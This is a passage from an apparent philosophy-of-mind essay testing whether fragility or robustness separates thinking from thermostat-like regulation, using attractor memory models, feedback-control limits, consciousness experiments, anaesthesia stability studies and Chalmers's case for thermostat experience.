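*Noise-Enhanced Associative Memories* analyses a related design in which the neurons' own computations are noisy. The probability of recalling the wrong pattern can still be made extremely small as long as this internal noise stays below a threshold.

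Patterns with many parts can survive noise very well. In Hopfield's network, they survive because the many correct parts together outweigh the damaged ones. This isn't access cognition, because a network that restores a damaged picture of a face doesn't infer anything from the face.

### Why graded memories drift

People can remember things that vary continuously, such as the place where a light flashed or a shade of blue. A common model for such memories is a ring of neurons in which each one excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest. This produces a "bump" of activity whose position on the ring represents the remembered value. If noise distorts the bump's shape, the network soon restores it, but if noise moves the bump round the ring, the network does not move it back, because every position is equally stable. The network therefore regulates the bump's shape as a thermostat regulates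 a room's temperature, while the bump's position drifts like the temperature of the tank.

Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, worked out how fast this happens. The variance of the position grows as 2Dt, where t is the time since the stimulus and D is a measure of how fast the bump spreads. D is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. If the typical error is 2° after one second, it will be 6° after nine seconds, and four times as many neurons would reduce that to 3°. (On a ring the error can't grow for ever, because the bump eventually has an equal chance of being anywhere.)

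They also proved a lower limit on the drift:

2Dτ ≥ 1/(Jτ)

Here τ is the time constant of the neurons, roughly how long each one retains its input, and J measures how much information about the bump's position their electrical spikes carry per second. The left side is how much the position's variance grows in a time τ. The right side is the variance of an ideal observer's estimate of the position from all the spikes in that time. For example, if τ is 10 milliseconds and the observer can locate the bump to within 0.2° in that time, the variance grows by at least 0.04 square degrees every 10 milliseconds. Over one second that adds up to at least 4 square degrees, a typical error of 2° or more. Reading the spikes for longer than τ doesn't help much, because the bump moves in the meantime.

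Recordings from monkeys fit this model. Two rhesus monkeys saw a spot flash for half a second at one of eight positions, waited three seconds, and then looked at the place where it had been. Sometimes they looked slightly too far clockwise or anticlockwise. By the end of the wait, the activity of 204 neurons in the prefrontal cortex had shifted as the wandering-bump model predicts. The shift averaged 4.4°, and the difference between the clockwise and anticlockwise glances averaged 7°. The correlation between a neuron's firing and the monkey's upcoming error was weak on average, but it grew during the wait, as expected if small errors accumulate.

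It is less clear that human memory works this way. *Interareal coupling reduces encoding variability in multi-area models of spatial working memory* cites behavioural experiments in which errors grow in proportion to the delay. But *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* finds that human short-term memory deteriorates differently from a network that stores a value directly, and suggests that the brain might first encode the value in a form that resists noise.

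A memory can resist noise by rounding off the value it stores. Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues (2019), in *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory*, found that memories in humans and monkeys move towards a few stable values, which introduces a bias but reduces random drift. Suppose a memory for colour has only eight stable values, spaced 45° apart on a colour wheel. Rounding to the nearest one gives a typical error of 45/√12, or about 13°. A continuous memory that drifts by 2° in the first second takes about 42 seconds to become that inaccurate, so rounding is more accurate only when the memory has to last longer than that.

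Panichello and colleagues also found that the pull towards the stable values strengthens when people hold more items in mind, and that it adapts to which values are common in their surroundings. To this extent, people regulate the contents of working memory. The analogy with a thermostat is limited because working memory has several stable values, and the stimulus largely determines which one a memory moves towards.

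In some tasks the brain seems to use only two states. Chaudhuri and Fiete wrote in 2016 that uncontroversial examples of such discrete memories were hard to find. Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) described mice that had to remember during a delay whether to lick left or right. When the researchers used light to disturb neurons midway through the delay, the activity returned to either the "left" pattern or the "right" one. The differences between trials also shrank during the delay, whereas they should have grown if the activity had been drifting.

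### Retention by feedback control

A memory can also use feedback control directly. For example, a controller for the water tank could have no set point and oppose any change, cooling the water when the temperature rises and heating it when the temperature falls. If the controller cancels nine-tenths of every random push, the tank's typical error after 100 hours is 0.5 °C instead of 5 °C, and the error takes 10,000 hours to reach 5 °C.

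Chaudhuri and Fiete describe neural networks that work on this principle, using fast inhibition to counteract changes of state. Such a network regulates its rate of change around a set point of zero, so it retains the last value it was given.

This gives the defender a better reply to the complaint that regulation removes information, since some brain circuits might use feedback control to retain their contents. However, the improved controller would only let the water tank store the value 37 for longer, without letting it do anything more with that value.

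### A hundred parts that all have to work

Noise is not the only threat to a pattern with many parts, since the parts can also fail. Suppose a pattern has 100 parts, each of which is right with probability 0.99, and that the failures are independent. The probability that they are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the pattern as a whole is more likely to be wrong than right. A thermostat with three parts of the same quality works with probability 0.97. This seems to support the idea that complicated minds must be fragile.

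The calculation assumes that there is only one copy of each part. With three copies and a majority vote, a part fails only if at least two of its copies do. The probability that it is right is then

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and all 100 parts are right with probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 0.97. The cost is 200 extra parts and a reliable way to count the votes.

Many patterns also don't need every part to be right. At the same failure rate, a Hopfield network that can repair up to five errors in a 100-part pattern would recover the pattern more than 999 times in 1,000, without any copies.

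Copies help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose each copy still fails one time in a hundred, but half of these failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three copies at once. The probability that all 100 parts are right drops from 0.97 to about 0.60. Polk, Litwin-Kumar and Doiron (2012), in *Correlated neural variability in persistent state networks*, point out that models of short-term memory often assume independent noise in each cell, which makes the memory more stable. However, recordings from pairs of cortical neurons show that their activity is correlated.

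Even so, brains have some spare capacity. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* reports that when experimenters disturb activity in the prefrontal cortex of mice during a short-term memory task, the memory can recover if the disturbance affects one side of the brain, but not if it affects both. An ordinary thermostat is more fragile in this respect, because it has one sensor and one switch and stops working if either fails.

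A part can also change slightly instead of failing. The ring of neurons needs mutual excitation that exactly balances each cell's decay. Small changes in the connections break the continuous range of positions into separate stable points. Park, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, describes this sensitivity as severe because most changes, however small, destroy the ideal ring. But the NeurIPS paper of the same name concludes that such memories are "functionally robust", because a slightly altered network still behaves much like the original and its errors are limited.

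How sensitive a memory is also depends on its design. Chaudhuri and Fiete compare two networks that hold activity 100 times longer than a single cell does. If the excitatory feedback falls by 5 per cent, the network that relies on mutual excitation holds activity for about a fifth as long as before, while the network that opposes change loses only about 5 per cent of its memory time.

### A blanket control in a draught

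The equation in which the room strays by only 0.5 °C assumes that the thermostat measures the temperature correctly. *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes an electric blanket's instructions on where not to put the control. On a radiator, it will "think" the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. On a window sill in a cold draught, it will "think" the whole room is cold and make the bed too hot. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks around "think".

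A badly placed room thermostat has the same problem. If the air around it is 3 °C colder than the rest of the room, it will bring its corner to 20 °C and the rest to 23 °C. A larger k doesn't help, because the restoring force acts on the measured temperature, so a stronger force only brings the room to 23 °C sooner. The thermostat corrects some errors well, such as a sudden chill, but it can't correct the error caused by its own placement.

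A sleeper who wakes up too hot can work out why. She feels the draught when she reaches for the blanket control, remembers that she moved it yesterday, and puts it back beside the bed. To do this, she has to allow that the control's reading could be wrong and compare it with other things she knows. The control, like the thermostat, can't make that comparison because it has only one reading.

Random errors in a sensor cause a different problem, because the controller responds to them as if they were real changes in temperature. If ρ is the size of these errors, the variance of the room's temperature becomes

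V = (σ² + k²ρ²)/2k

Suppose ρ is 0.5 in the matching units. With k = 0.5, the typical deviation is 0.56 °C instead of 0.5 °C. Stronger regulation makes the room steadier only up to a point. Raising k to 1 reduces the deviation to 0.5 °C, but raising it to 4 increases the deviation to 0.73 °C, because the controller is then responding mostly to sensor errors.

### Why suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

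Even with a perfect sensor, a controller can't suppress every disturbance. In the 1940s the American engineer Hendrik Bode found a limit that applies to a large class of feedback systems:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Here ω is the frequency of a disturbance, and |S(ω)| is the size of its effect with the controller divided by the size of its effect without it. If |S| is 0.1, the controller reduces the effect tenfold and the logarithm is about −2.3. If |S| is 2, the controller doubles the effect and the logarithm is about 0.7. The integral adds the logarithms over all frequencies. Since the total is zero, suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others.

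Suppose a heating system reduces every disturbance with a frequency below 1 radian per hour tenfold. These disturbances take more than about six hours to repeat, like the daily temperature cycle. This band contributes −2.3 × 1 to the integral, so the rest of the range has to contribute +2.3. If the designer spreads this evenly between 1 and 5 radians per hour, the logarithm of |S| there is 2.3/4, or about 0.58, so |S| is about 1.8. Disturbances that repeat every two or three hours then have nearly twice the effect they would have with no controller.

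The reason is delay. Suppose a shop's door stands open for a delivery every two hours. By the time the radiators are fully hot, the driver has gone and the room is already warming up, so the late heat makes it too warm. The thermostat turns the radiators off, and they may be cold when the next delivery arrives.

The result holds when the system is stable without the controller and the controller's response to very fast changes fades quickly enough. The heater in the room equation responded instantly, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to a real heater with a slow radiator and a slow sensor. Bode's integral doesn't exactly cover an on-off thermostat, because it assumes a response proportional to the error, though delay causes similar problems there. For a system that is unstable without control, like the plasma in a tokamak, the integral is greater than zero, so amplification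 must exceed suppression.

An engineer can choose which disturbances a regulator makes worse, and will usually choose ones that seldom occur. So a good regulator is robust against the disturbances its designer expected but may be fragile against others. Fragility therefore doesn't distinguish minds from thermostats.

### Whether thinking has to be fragile

Fragility is not sufficient for access cognition. The tank of water loses its stored number within days, and a house of cards collapses when one card slips, but neither can reason.

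Vulnerability to noise doesn't seem to be necessary for access either. Suppose a surgeon could replace the circuits that hold a telephone number in someone's mind with a digital memory that has the same connections to the rest of her brain. She could still say the number, dial it, and notice that it ends with the year of her birth, but she would no longer forget it when a friend asked her the time. By Block's test she would have as much access to the number as before, and for longer. Extra copies of the circuits would also protect the number against failing parts without limiting how she could use it. Whether conscious states in actual brains are more or less stable than unconscious ones is a separate, empirical question.

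The more modest claim that a content must be able to give way to new information may be right. If nothing could change someone's belief that the shop is open, she couldn't use a "closed" sign to correct it. This requirement is in some tension with stability. Chaudhuri and Fiete point out that a memory built from slow components lasts a long time but is also slow to change. If its time constant is a minute, an input lasting half a second moves it less than 1 per cent of the distance it would move if the input continued indefinitely. Fast components that support one another can hold a state just as long and still respond quickly to a strong input.

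This may partly explain why the friend's question was so disruptive. Working memory holds fewer than ten items and has to take in new ones quickly, so a question can easily displace a number. But being replaceable by the right input is different from being vulnerable to noise. A finger can flip a light switch that the vibration of a passing lorry leaves in place, so a device with no mind can meet this requirement too.

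## Whether conscious contents are more stable than unconscious ones

Experiments on brains can test the fragility proposal more directly than examples like water tanks and light switches can. If fragility separates thinking from temperature control, whatever a person can currently think and talk about should be easier to disturb than what her brain does without her noticing.

Stability can belong to one content, such as the sight of a face, or to the state of the whole brain, such as being awake. The two can differ greatly. Someone watching traffic sees a new car every few seconds but stays awake all afternoon.

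### How a faint picture becomes visible

Experimenters often study conscious contents by showing people the same faint picture many times. People see it on some trials and miss it on others. Since the picture doesn't change, it can't explain a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) count a content as consciously accessed if the person can report it in words or with a deliberate gesture, which is close to Block's idea of access.

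A faint stimulus produces strong, lasting activity in a monkey's frontal cortex when the monkey reports it, and weaker activity that soon dies away when the monkey misses it. Workspace theorists attribute this difference to ignition. Groups of neurons in distant parts of the cortex excite one another, and if a stimulus pushes their activity above a threshold, this mutual excitation amplifies the activity and sustains it after the stimulus has gone. Below the threshold, the activity fades.

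A simple model shows how a small difference in the stimulus can become a large one in the brain. Let a be the network's activity, between 0 and 1, and suppose that at each step

a_next = a²(3 − 2a)

The threshold is 0.5. If the stimulus brings the activity to 0.55, it climbs to 0.92 after six steps, but if the stimulus brings it only to 0.45, it falls to 0.08. The network recovers from small disturbances. Ignition therefore predicts that accessible contents are fairly robust, the opposite of what the fragility proposal predicts.

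Someone who sees the picture may also memorize it and prepare an answer, and both produce brain activity. Cohen (2024) explains that experiments that ask for reports may therefore overestimate how much brain activity belongs to conscious perception itself. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings from electrodes inside human skulls, it's still unclear how much early prefrontal activity reflects preparation to report. This is a bigger problem for theories of experience than for theories of access, because access partly means being ready for report.

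### Faces and houses in a coloured square

*Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations* (Schurger et al., 2010) reports a brain-scanning experiment with twelve people. Each trial showed a line drawing of a face or a house in two equally bright colours. People saw the drawing when both eyes received the same version, but when one eye received a version with the colours swapped, the colours fused and they saw only a flickering, yellowish square.

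The participants said whether each drawing was a face or a house, guessing if necessary, and bet money on their answers. They were right almost every time about the visible drawings. With the invisible ones they were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and they bet high no more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Their brains still registered something about the invisible drawings. A computer program using activity in the temporal lobes could tell faces from houses 63 per cent of the time when the drawings were visible and 58 per cent when they weren't. A program trained on activity from the visible drawings did no better than chance on the invisible ones, so the brain apparently encoded the two differently.

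The researchers then measured how similar the activity was from one trial to the next. They treated the activity in a set of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner distinguishes, as an arrow whose length is the activity's strength and whose direction is its pattern. With two voxels, activity of (3, 1) and (6, 2) has the same pattern at different strengths, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same strength but point 53° apart. The direction varied less between trials when people could see the drawings, but the length did not differ, so a stronger signal doesn't explain the more consistent patterns.

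However, this difference appeared only in the voxels that carried the most information about the invisible drawings. In the voxels whose activity best distinguished visible faces from visible houses, the pattern was no more consistent for visible drawings than for invisible ones. The difference would be stronger evidence that conscious contents are reproducible if it had appeared in these voxels, where the brain encoded those contents best. The scanner also took only one image every two seconds, so it couldn't show whether a pattern held steady while someone was looking at a face.

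### A tune and a drone

Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived*, looked for steadiness within single trials. They recorded the brain's magnetic field, which changes as quickly as the activity that produces it, while people watched for faint stimuli. Variability between trials fell after the stimulus appeared, and fell further on trials when people saw it. On those trials the pattern also changed less from moment to moment, and the researchers could tell from this steadiness alone whether someone had seen the stimulus. They applied the same measure to electrical recordings from patients with disorders of consciousness who were listening to sounds. The results varied with doctors' judgments of how conscious each patient was.

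Another study from the same research group, published the same year, suggested the opposite. In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, Salti and colleagues (2015) trained a program to work out where a stimulus had appeared from brain activity at one moment, then tested it on activity at other moments. The program works at those other moments as long as the pattern of activity stays the same. It worked better across moments on trials when people had not seen the stimulus, which suggests that the unseen patterns were more stable.

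Biyu He (2018), in *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception*, points out that neural activity can be reproducible without being steady, and vice versa. It can change in the same way on every trial, or hold constant within each trial but in a pattern that differs between trials. Studies have consistently found that seen stimuli produce more reproducible activity than unseen ones, but they disagree about whether the activity is also steadier.

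A third study, *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (2017), may explain the disagreement. People watched for a faint striped patch that appeared for about a twentieth of a second. The study found that the earlier measure of steadiness mostly picks up fast activity, while the decoding program mostly picks up slow activity, which rises and falls a few times a second at most. When people saw the patch, the fast activity changed more slowly than when they missed it, and the slow activity changed more quickly. Only the slow activity reliably indicated whether someone had seen the patch on a particular trial.

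Biyu He therefore describes conscious perception as a sequence of brain activity patterns that withstands small disturbances but never settles on any one pattern. The sequence isn't especially complicated at the scale of whole-head recordings, where five independent directions account for more than 70 per cent of the variance and the effective dimension is no more than about ten. The starting point also matters, because the slow activity already differed up to a second before the patch appeared, depending on whether the person was about to see it.

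If she is right, perceiving is robust in a different way from room temperature, because a disturbed perception rejoins a sequence instead of returning to a set value. But a washing machine also follows a robust sequence, so this kind of robustness can't be what makes a perception conscious.

Maintaining information isn't enough for awareness either, even in a human brain. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, found that high-level areas of the cortex can partly maintain information about a stimulus that the person never saw. Anyone who thinks maintaining a pattern is sufficient for awareness has to account for this case as well as thermostats.

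### Thirty-two rectangles and a late cue

Some memories are fragile in the way the proposal describes. In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) showed people up to 32 small rectangles, each upright or on its side, for a quarter of a second. After a gap, rectangles reappeared in the same places, and participants had to say whether the one indicated by a cue had turned.

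People performed as if they had remembered about four rectangles when the cue appeared just after the second set, but at least ten more when it appeared during the gap, one second after the first set had vanished. The cue came about equally long after the first set in both conditions, so the wait doesn't explain the difference.

To estimate how many items someone remembers, the researchers used the formula

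K = (h + c − 1)N

where N is the number of rectangles, h is the proportion of changes the person notices, and c is the proportion of unchanged rectangles she correctly calls unchanged. Someone who only guesses gets half of each right, so K is zero. With 32 rectangles, being right 56 per cent of the time on both kinds of trial gives a K of about 4, and being right 72 per cent of the time gives about 14.

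Sligte and colleagues call the extra capacity fragile visual short-term memory. A flash of plain light before the cue did not reduce it. But when they briefly showed a new set of rectangles in the same places, the whole advantage disappeared, even though they had told people to ignore that set. Without such interference, the extra capacity shrank steadily but still gave an advantage after four seconds.

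People might have remembered the rectangles in groups rather than individually. To prevent this, the researchers rotated all the other rectangles between the two displays. A further experiment with 40 people suggested that the rotation had exaggerated the advantage of an early cue by about a fifth. With letters, numbers and astrological symbols, which are hard to group, people still remembered about twice as many when the cue came early. The original experiment had only ten participants, who first practised for three hours.

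### Whether people experienced all the rectangles

Block and Lamme think that people in such experiments experience more than they can access. Participants typically feel that they saw all the items, and an early cue lets them answer correctly about many rectangles that they would otherwise lose. On Lamme's theory, experience arises when visual areas of the cortex send signals back and forth, even if no signal reaches the frontal areas needed for report. Fragile memory could result from such local activity, in which case we would have experience without access. Sligte and colleagues were more cautious, writing that researchers still had to show that the fragile memories were perceptual rather than unconscious and that they depended on these local exchanges.

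Critics reply that the brain could have held the information without the person experiencing it. Dehaene and Changeux distinguish between subliminal stimuli, which are too weak to reach awareness even with attention, and preconscious ones, which are strong enough but haven't received attention. On this view, each rectangle was preconscious until a cue drew attention to it. The feeling of having seen everything could come from a general impression that the screen was full of rectangles, without any experience of which way each one lay.

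Other critics doubt that a separate fragile store exists. *Working Memory and Consciousness* calls its existence controversial. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* notes that many researchers assume late cues work within ordinary working memory, perhaps by protecting one item before new ones interfere with it.

Block himself defines an accessible content as one that is ready for use. Each rectangle may therefore have been accessible already, since the person needed only a cue to report it. If so, the limit applies to how many rectangles someone can use at once, and the experiment isn't a case of experience without access. Block can reply that a content isn't "ready and waiting" in his sense if it still has to be selected. The experiment doesn't settle which account of readiness is better.

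The findings count against the idea that fragility is a sign of access. The rectangles that people could still report after new ones appeared had survived the new input. Block and Lamme hold that the fragile rectangles were experienced but not accessed, while their critics hold that people were not conscious of them until a cue came. Neither account links access to fragility, and on both, attention seems to make an item easier to use and harder to overwrite.

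A correlation between robustness and access doesn't show that robustness produces access, because attention could cause both. Plenty of robust contents are inaccessible. For example, native speakers retain the grammar of their language for decades, but few can state its rules.

### Opposite results under anaesthesia

An anaesthetic changes the state of the whole brain rather than just one content. If conscious brain states were fragile, we would expect losing consciousness to make brain activity more stable. Some researchers have found that it does, and others have found the opposite.

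Both groups model the brain's activity as a combination of patterns, or modes, each of which grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at every time step. After ten steps, about 35 per cent of a disturbance is left if the factor is 0.9, and about 90 per cent if it is 0.99. If the factor is above 1, the disturbance grows. A factor just below 1 therefore means a weak restoring force, as in a room whose heating barely responds to the cold.

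*Loss of Consciousness Is Associated with Stabilization of Cortical Activity* (Solovey, Alonso and colleagues, 2015) used recordings from electrode grids covering much of one side of monkeys' brains. Brain activity became more stable under anaesthetics that work in quite different ways, and the change reversed when the animals woke up. *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings* (Alonso, Proekt and colleagues, 2014) studied people receiving the anaesthetic propofol and found that, while they were awake, many modes of their cortical activity were at the edge of instability. These results are probably the best evidence for the fragility proposal, since they suggest that disturbances last in a conscious brain.

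In 2024, Adam Eisen and his colleagues at MIT reported that propofol made the activity of monkeys' brains less stable. They also built a simple network of artificial neurons. According to MIT News, increasing the inhibition in this network, as propofol does in the brain, destabilised it too. Ila Fiete, one of the researchers, calls the effect paradoxical, because we would expect inhibition to quieten a network. But inhibition can make a network more active if it acts on neurons that inhibit others.

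Both groups found their effects in monkeys and both used propofol, so neither the species nor the drug can explain the conflict. Differences in the recordings and models are more likely causes. Eisen's group recorded local electrical activity within the cortex. Its model also included past values of the signals, which can help compensate for parts of the brain that no electrode reaches.

Researchers can also mean different things by "stable" even when they study the same modes. Suppose an anaesthetic makes nine modes out of ten die away faster and the tenth die away much more slowly. A researcher who counts the modes near instability will conclude that the brain has become more stable, while one who measures how long a disturbance takes to disappear completely will conclude that it has become less stable. I know of no reason to think either is wrong.

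Both results could also be true, but at different moments. In the model from *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus*, propofol makes the waking state less stable, which fits the idea that the brain then switches abruptly to a different state. That new state could itself be very stable. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes a warning sign of such a switch in healthy volunteers. As the dose of propofol rose, slow fluctuations in the links between brain regions showed critical slowing, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. But this explanation is incomplete, because Eisen's group found the instability while the animals were unconscious, not only while they were losing consciousness.

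Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* (2025) studied 15 people who inhaled xenon, another anaesthetic. For most of them, the number of unstable modes matched their level of consciousness more closely than it matched the gas concentration. This suggests that changes in stability are related to consciousness itself and aren't just a side effect of the drug. But *Propofol anesthesia induces a brain state of intermediate consciousness* (Dissouky, Bröhl and colleagues, 2026) still describes propofol's effect on the stability of human brain networks as unclear.

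### The echo of a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index measures how complicated the brain's response to a disturbance is, rather than how quickly the disturbance dies away. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons beneath it fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. Researchers turn the recording into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. A one means the pulse produced a clear response at that place and moment.

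A program then compresses the table by looking for repetition, much as a computer does when it makes a zip file. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) calls this method Lempel-Ziv compression. The harder the table is to compress, the higher the score.

A brain can get a low score in two ways. If only one of ten places responds, nine rows are all zeros and take almost no space to store. If all ten respond in the same way, the program can store one row and an instruction to repeat it. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place.

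In someone who is awake, a magnetic pulse to the brain sets off a chain of activity that travels between distant regions. *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* describes how the brain still responds in dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics, but much more simply. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drop in complexity in rats under propofol and sevoflurane, measured with a small electric current instead of a magnetic pulse.

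Doctors would like to use the index for patients who can't speak or move. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested it on 24 people with severe brain injuries, using a cut-off that earlier researchers had validated on a separate group. Eleven of the twelve patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, scored above the cut-off. Of the eleven patients who were awake but showed no signs of awareness, seven scored below it and four scored above it. Those four might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong about them, and researchers couldn't find out by asking them.

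### How a thermostat would score

A thermostat's response to a disturbance is very simple. In the room with a proportional heater, a drop of 2 °C shrinks to 1.2 °C after an hour and 0.7 °C after two. One number, the strength of the restoring force, describes the whole recovery. An on-off thermostat's behavior is also simple. If its heater runs for twenty minutes in every eighty, its record in ten-minute steps is a repeating 11000000, which a program can compress to those eight digits and an instruction to repeat them.

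Complexity sorts the earlier examples better than fragility does. The tank of water is fragile, but if someone adds a little hot water, it just stays a little warmer. A draught in one of the hundred separate rooms affects only that room. Both would score low on complexity, as would a sleeping brain, while a waking brain scores high. Complexity also at least partly avoids the dispute over anaesthesia, because a response can be long-lasting and simple or brief and complex.

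The complexity of the brain's electrical activity isn't a perfect guide to consciousness, even in animals. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* reports that a drug applied to different parts of the cortex could change this complexity without a matching change in the level of consciousness. That study measured ongoing activity rather than the response to a pulse, so it doesn't count directly against the index.

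A high score would prove much less about a machine than about a patient. Researchers chose the cut-off by testing people, and, as with workspace theory, a machine might lack some background condition that all human brains meet. There is also no standard for what counts as a pulse in a machine or which of its parts to record.

Some machines that nobody thinks are conscious, such as good encryption programs, would probably score very well. Changing a single letter of a message affects the whole encrypted version, altering about half of its digits in a pattern too irregular for a compression program to shorten. A theory on which a complex response is sufficient for consciousness therefore faces its own version of the thermostat objection.

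## Whether a thermostat could have experience

The experience version of the objection depends on the premise that a thermostat feels nothing. A thermostat fails Block's test of access, but this doesn't establish the premise, because experience might occur without access, as Block believes. Its simple response to a disturbance doesn't establish the premise either, because researchers have checked the link between complexity and consciousness only in people and other animals.

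Chalmers has made the best-known case that a thermostat might have experience. Unlike McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, he doesn't claim that they think, so he doesn't dispute the access version of the objection.

### From a talking network to a thermostat

Chalmers's *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* replies to Lloyd's proposal to use simple artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. One of these networks, NETtalk, turns written English into speech sounds. Chalmers asked, partly in fun, why Lloyd had not gone further and chosen a thermostat. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and it registers the difference between hot and cold much as NETtalk registers differences between sounds. Lloyd emphasized that a network can hold several pieces of information in the same units. Chalmers answered that the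 simplest experience shouldn't need this, since a creature so badly injured that it could sense only hot and cold would still have experiences.

The serious part of the commentary is about what experience might require. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too demanding, because dogs and cats plausibly have experiences they can't report. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too demanding. People see things at the edge of their visual field without thinking about seeing them, and a dog might see without a concept of sight.

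Complexity is no better as a criterion, because it matters only for what it lets a system do. Living things are complex because adapting and reproducing take complicated machinery, but a scrapyard can be just as complicated without being alive. Someone who says a thermostat is too simple to feel anything therefore has to say what the missing parts would do. The plasma controller, with its 92 measurements, raised the same problem for access cognition.

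Chalmers suggests that the essential feature of a case like human colour vision seems to be that the brain distinguishes one colour from another and makes the result available to the overall system for controlling behaviour. Even a very simple system might do that, so he finds it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

Chalmers is right that nobody has identified the function that would make complexity matter, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. In 1800, salt beef lacked the substance in lemons that prevents scurvy, even though nobody could yet name that substance.

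### What counts as the overall system

The phrase "available to the overall system" can mean that a signal reaches whatever parts the system happens to have, or that it reaches many processes that can each use it differently, such as speech, memory, planning and movement in a person. A thermostat, whose overall system is a sensor and a switch, meets the first condition. So does a doorbell, which distinguishes being pressed from not being pressed and uses the difference to control its only behaviour. The thermostat does not meet the second condition, for the same reason that it fails Block's test.

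Chalmers needs the looser meaning, but the human evidence favours the stricter one. When sensors in the artery walls detect a rise in blood pressure, the brainstem responds by slowing the heart. This discrimination controls behaviour, and it is about as close as a person comes to having an internal thermostat. Yet she doesn't feel it happening, and she needs a cuff to find out her blood pressure.

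In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers replies that a process a person doesn't notice in herself might have an experience of its own that doesn't belong to her, just as she has no access to other people's experiences. This reply is consistent. But we learned that experience goes with availability by comparing what people report feeling with what goes on in them unnoticed. If the unnoticed processes have experiences too, we can't use that comparison to determine where experience is absent, and we lose much of our reason for linking experience with availability.

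### Information with two aspects

Chalmers also has a theory on which a thermostat's experience would be unsurprising. The theory, set out in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), starts from the idea of an information space, a set of possible states and the differences between them. A physical system embodies such a space when the differences between its states lead to different effects. In colour vision, the brain appears to encode each colour by its position on three scales: red to green, yellow to blue, and dark to light. The colours people experience also form a three-dimensional space, so the processing and the experience share the same structure.

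Based on matches like this, he proposes the double-aspect principle, which says that information, or at least some information, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He rejects the idea that showing how a mechanism works can explain experience, and treats the link between the two aspects as a basic law of nature.

Only differences that have effects count as information here. A room thermostat keeps its heater running at both 12 °C and 17 °C, so if it had experiences, they would presumably be the same at both temperatures. The thermostat in Chalmers's example also controls a cooler, so it has three states: heating, cooling and doing nothing. He imagines a different experience for each state and compares them to seeing all black, all white or all grey. He then withdraws the comparison because even a uniform grey field has far more structure than a thermostat's experience could have.

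One of Chalmers's arguments for the principle concerns why people say that they are conscious. The parts of the brain that produce speech receive a colour's position in the colour space, but not the wavelengths of light or the firing of neurons behind it. A person asked how red differs from green can therefore say only that they are different. Information thus helps to explain why people judge that their experiences have qualities they can't describe. Chalmers thinks that whatever explains these judgments is probably also the basis of experience.

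Even if that is right about people, it gives little reason to think a thermostat has experience, because a thermostat makes no judgments about its own states. The match between the structure of colour vision and the structure of colour experience also involves information that is widely available in the brain. Extending the principle to all information is a further step, as Chalmers acknowledges. He calls the principle "extremely speculative", poses the suggestion about thermostats as a question, and allows that perhaps only some kinds of information have an experiential aspect.

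In the later book he considers possible restrictions. The system may have to amplify the information until it makes a large difference, or only certain active kinds of causation may count. He has reason to want some restriction because one mechanism can be divided into states in many ways. An ordinary thermostat has two states if we go by whether the heater is on, but a great many if we go by how far its metal strip has bent. A brain can be divided in vastly more ways, and Chalmers finds it harder to believe that one head contains many slightly different experiences than that a thermostat has experience. He suspects that there is a restriction but that thermostats might satisfy it.

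### Down the scale from dogs

Chalmers's other argument, which doesn't need the double-aspect principle, starts with dogs, which few people doubt have experiences. Mice seem much the same on a smaller scale. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer and fewer distinctions, followed by small neural networks and finally thermostats. If experience stopped suddenly at the slug, a fairly rich experience would give way to none at all. If it faded faster than perception did, some animals would perceive a great deal and experience almost none of it. Chalmers thinks it is more natural for experience to get simpler as perception does, down to a system that makes only one or two distinctions.

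Chalmers adds that any particular cutoff for experience would seem arbitrary. It would be odd if a system with n parts had no experience and one with n + 1 parts did. Baldness needs no sharp cutoff, because in borderline cases it is unsettled whether a man is bald. Chalmers doubts that it could be unsettled in the same way whether a system has experience.

A gradual series can still contain a boundary. Water cooled a tenth of a degree at a time freezes at 0 °C, a temperature that seems arbitrary until you know how the molecules in ice bond. Chalmers believes that basic laws link physical processes with experience, so he can't rule out a law that sets a threshold for experience.

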